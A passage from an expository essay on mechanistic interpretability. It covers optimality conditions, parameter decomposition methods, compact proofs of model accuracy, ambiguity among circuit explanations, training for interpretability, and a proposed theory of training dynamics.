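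A network can be easy to explain, however, even when its training data is hard to recover. With squared activations, the KKT conditions give $Mw_j=w_j/(2a_j)$ for each neuron with input weights $w_j$ and nonzero output weight $a_j$. Each such $w_j$ is therefore an eigenvector of $M$, meaning that $M$ only scales it. This describes the neurons compactly, even though nobody could recover the individual examples. Conversely, recovering 100 photographs from a network would not reveal how it recognises an animal.

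### Starting from the weights alone

Other methods do not use an optimality condition. Braun and colleagues introduced one, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It looks for components, each the size of the whole network, that add up to the trained weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter and requires those few alone to reproduce the output. It also favours low-rank components.

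A singular value decomposition could not separate the five features in the pentagon model. But that model's matrix $W$ is the sum of five matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. An input with one active feature uses only one of these matrices, so a search for few active components favours splitting $W$ by feature. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in toy models of this kind, and in models that compress several computations into fewer neurons or spread one computation over several layers.

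They listed heavy computation and sensitivity to settings among the problems to solve next. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed both in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Their version splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts and learns to predict how much each part matters on each input. It then reduces the unimportant parts by random amounts and checks that the output stays about the same. They tested it on somewhat larger toy models, which are still far smaller than practical language models.

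In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers, trained to pick the largest number in a short list, to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on every possible input would also prove its accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million lists to check. An analyst who knows how the model finds the largest number can write a shorter proof that covers many lists at once.

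They tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Suppose an explanation gives the correct answer a lead of 1, and 200 unexplained terms could each change that lead by 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically change it by about 0.14 in total. But a proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for a change of 2, so it cannot guarantee the answer. A proof about Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network would have to handle the tenth of the energy outside the main frequency in the same way.

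| Approach | What it assumes about the weights | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality condition | They are near a solution of a known objective | The formula misses the weights by a measurable amount |
| Parameter decomposition | They are a sum of simple parts, few of which matter on each input | Reproducing the output takes many parts or complicated ones |
| Compact proof | Nothing about how they arose, but the analyst supplies an explanation | The guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful |

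Researchers could combine these approaches, using a theorem about the solution's form as a guide to which parts to look for, and a compact proof to test whether departures from that form matter.

#### Several explanations of one network

Several different explanations of a network can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also found that several algorithms could match the same network's activations, and that one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

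This is a problem for the last step of the argument, because even if we know the weights exactly, we still have to choose between descriptions of them. If all the candidates are accurate, knowing the objective cannot settle that choice directly, but it might help indirectly by predicting which features recur. A feature that a penalty favours should reappear when researchers retrain the network from another random start, while a description that fits by accident should often stop fitting.

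Some of the ambiguity may also be harmless. Two circuits may differ only in which of two duplicate neurons they include, and an analyst who wants to predict the network's answers can use either. The ambiguity matters when the explanations predict different answers for an input outside the test.

### Choosing a solution that is easier to explain

The difficulties so far come from trying to explain whatever solution training reaches. Researchers could instead train networks to reach solutions they can explain, as Gao and colleagues did by forcing most weights to zero.

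One objection is that such models will be less capable. Sparse weights and adversarial training both reduced capability, but other methods may not. A penalty or constraint changes the training objective, so it usually reduces performance on the original one. A method that only changes which of several equally good solutions training reaches need not reduce performance. Starting the biases at negative values, as Jermyn and colleagues did, is an example, at least in their wider toy networks. No one has shown that a change like this works in a large language model without reducing performance.

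Another objection is that researchers may be explaining a model that nobody uses. If the sparse model is too expensive to deploy, people will go on using a dense one that may work differently. The explanation is still useful if it leads to predictions that hold for the dense model. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did this, but it covers only one behaviour. The objection is therefore strong against general claims about a dense model, but much weaker against using an interpretable model itself for a narrow task where errors have serious consequences.

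Training can also make a network look simpler without simplifying its mechanism. Researchers who select models for low rank or good SAE reconstruction might get only those properties, because neither guarantees fewer features or smaller circuits. Measuring circuits is more direct, but the result depends on how faithful the circuit must be and on whether pruning has found a mechanism that the full model uses. The strongest test is whether an explanation correctly predicts what the unpruned network does on inputs that were not used to find the explanation. Few of the training methods in this literature have been tested this way.

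Some levels of weight decay also make training images easier to recover, which creates a privacy risk. A hospital that chose such training because it ties the weights more closely to the data might expose its patients' records.

### Joining training theory with interpretability

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training changes a network, and argue that it should develop together with mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the particular structures that develop in networks, to biology. They expect the theory to give interpretability firmer foundations, and argue that regulators will struggle to govern systems that nobody can clearly describe.

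Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is possible partly because researchers can observe so much. The architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every weight and gradient and repeat an experiment with one thing changed. In their view, networks are hard to understand because the interactions within them are complex, and physicists have often dealt with such complexity by finding simple laws for averages. They cite solvable models, limits such as infinite width, and regularities that recur across architectures as signs that the same is happening in deep learning. The proposed theory describes training as it happens, so it would not depend on the weights having reached a solution.

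Vardi's 2022 survey gives reasons for doubt. He wrote that our understanding of nonlinear regression networks was very limited, even for extremely simple models. He also suggested that looking for a function of the weights that training minimises may not help with ReLU networks in general. Simon and colleagues do not need such a function to exist, because they are looking for laws of training that hold on average.

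But a law about averages may be too coarse for an analyst who wants to explain one circuit. A theory could accurately predict a model's loss and the spread of its singular values without showing whether the model adds by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory should leave out detail, and they expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Modular addition is such a case, yet it is also where theorists have come closest to deriving a network's features from its objective.
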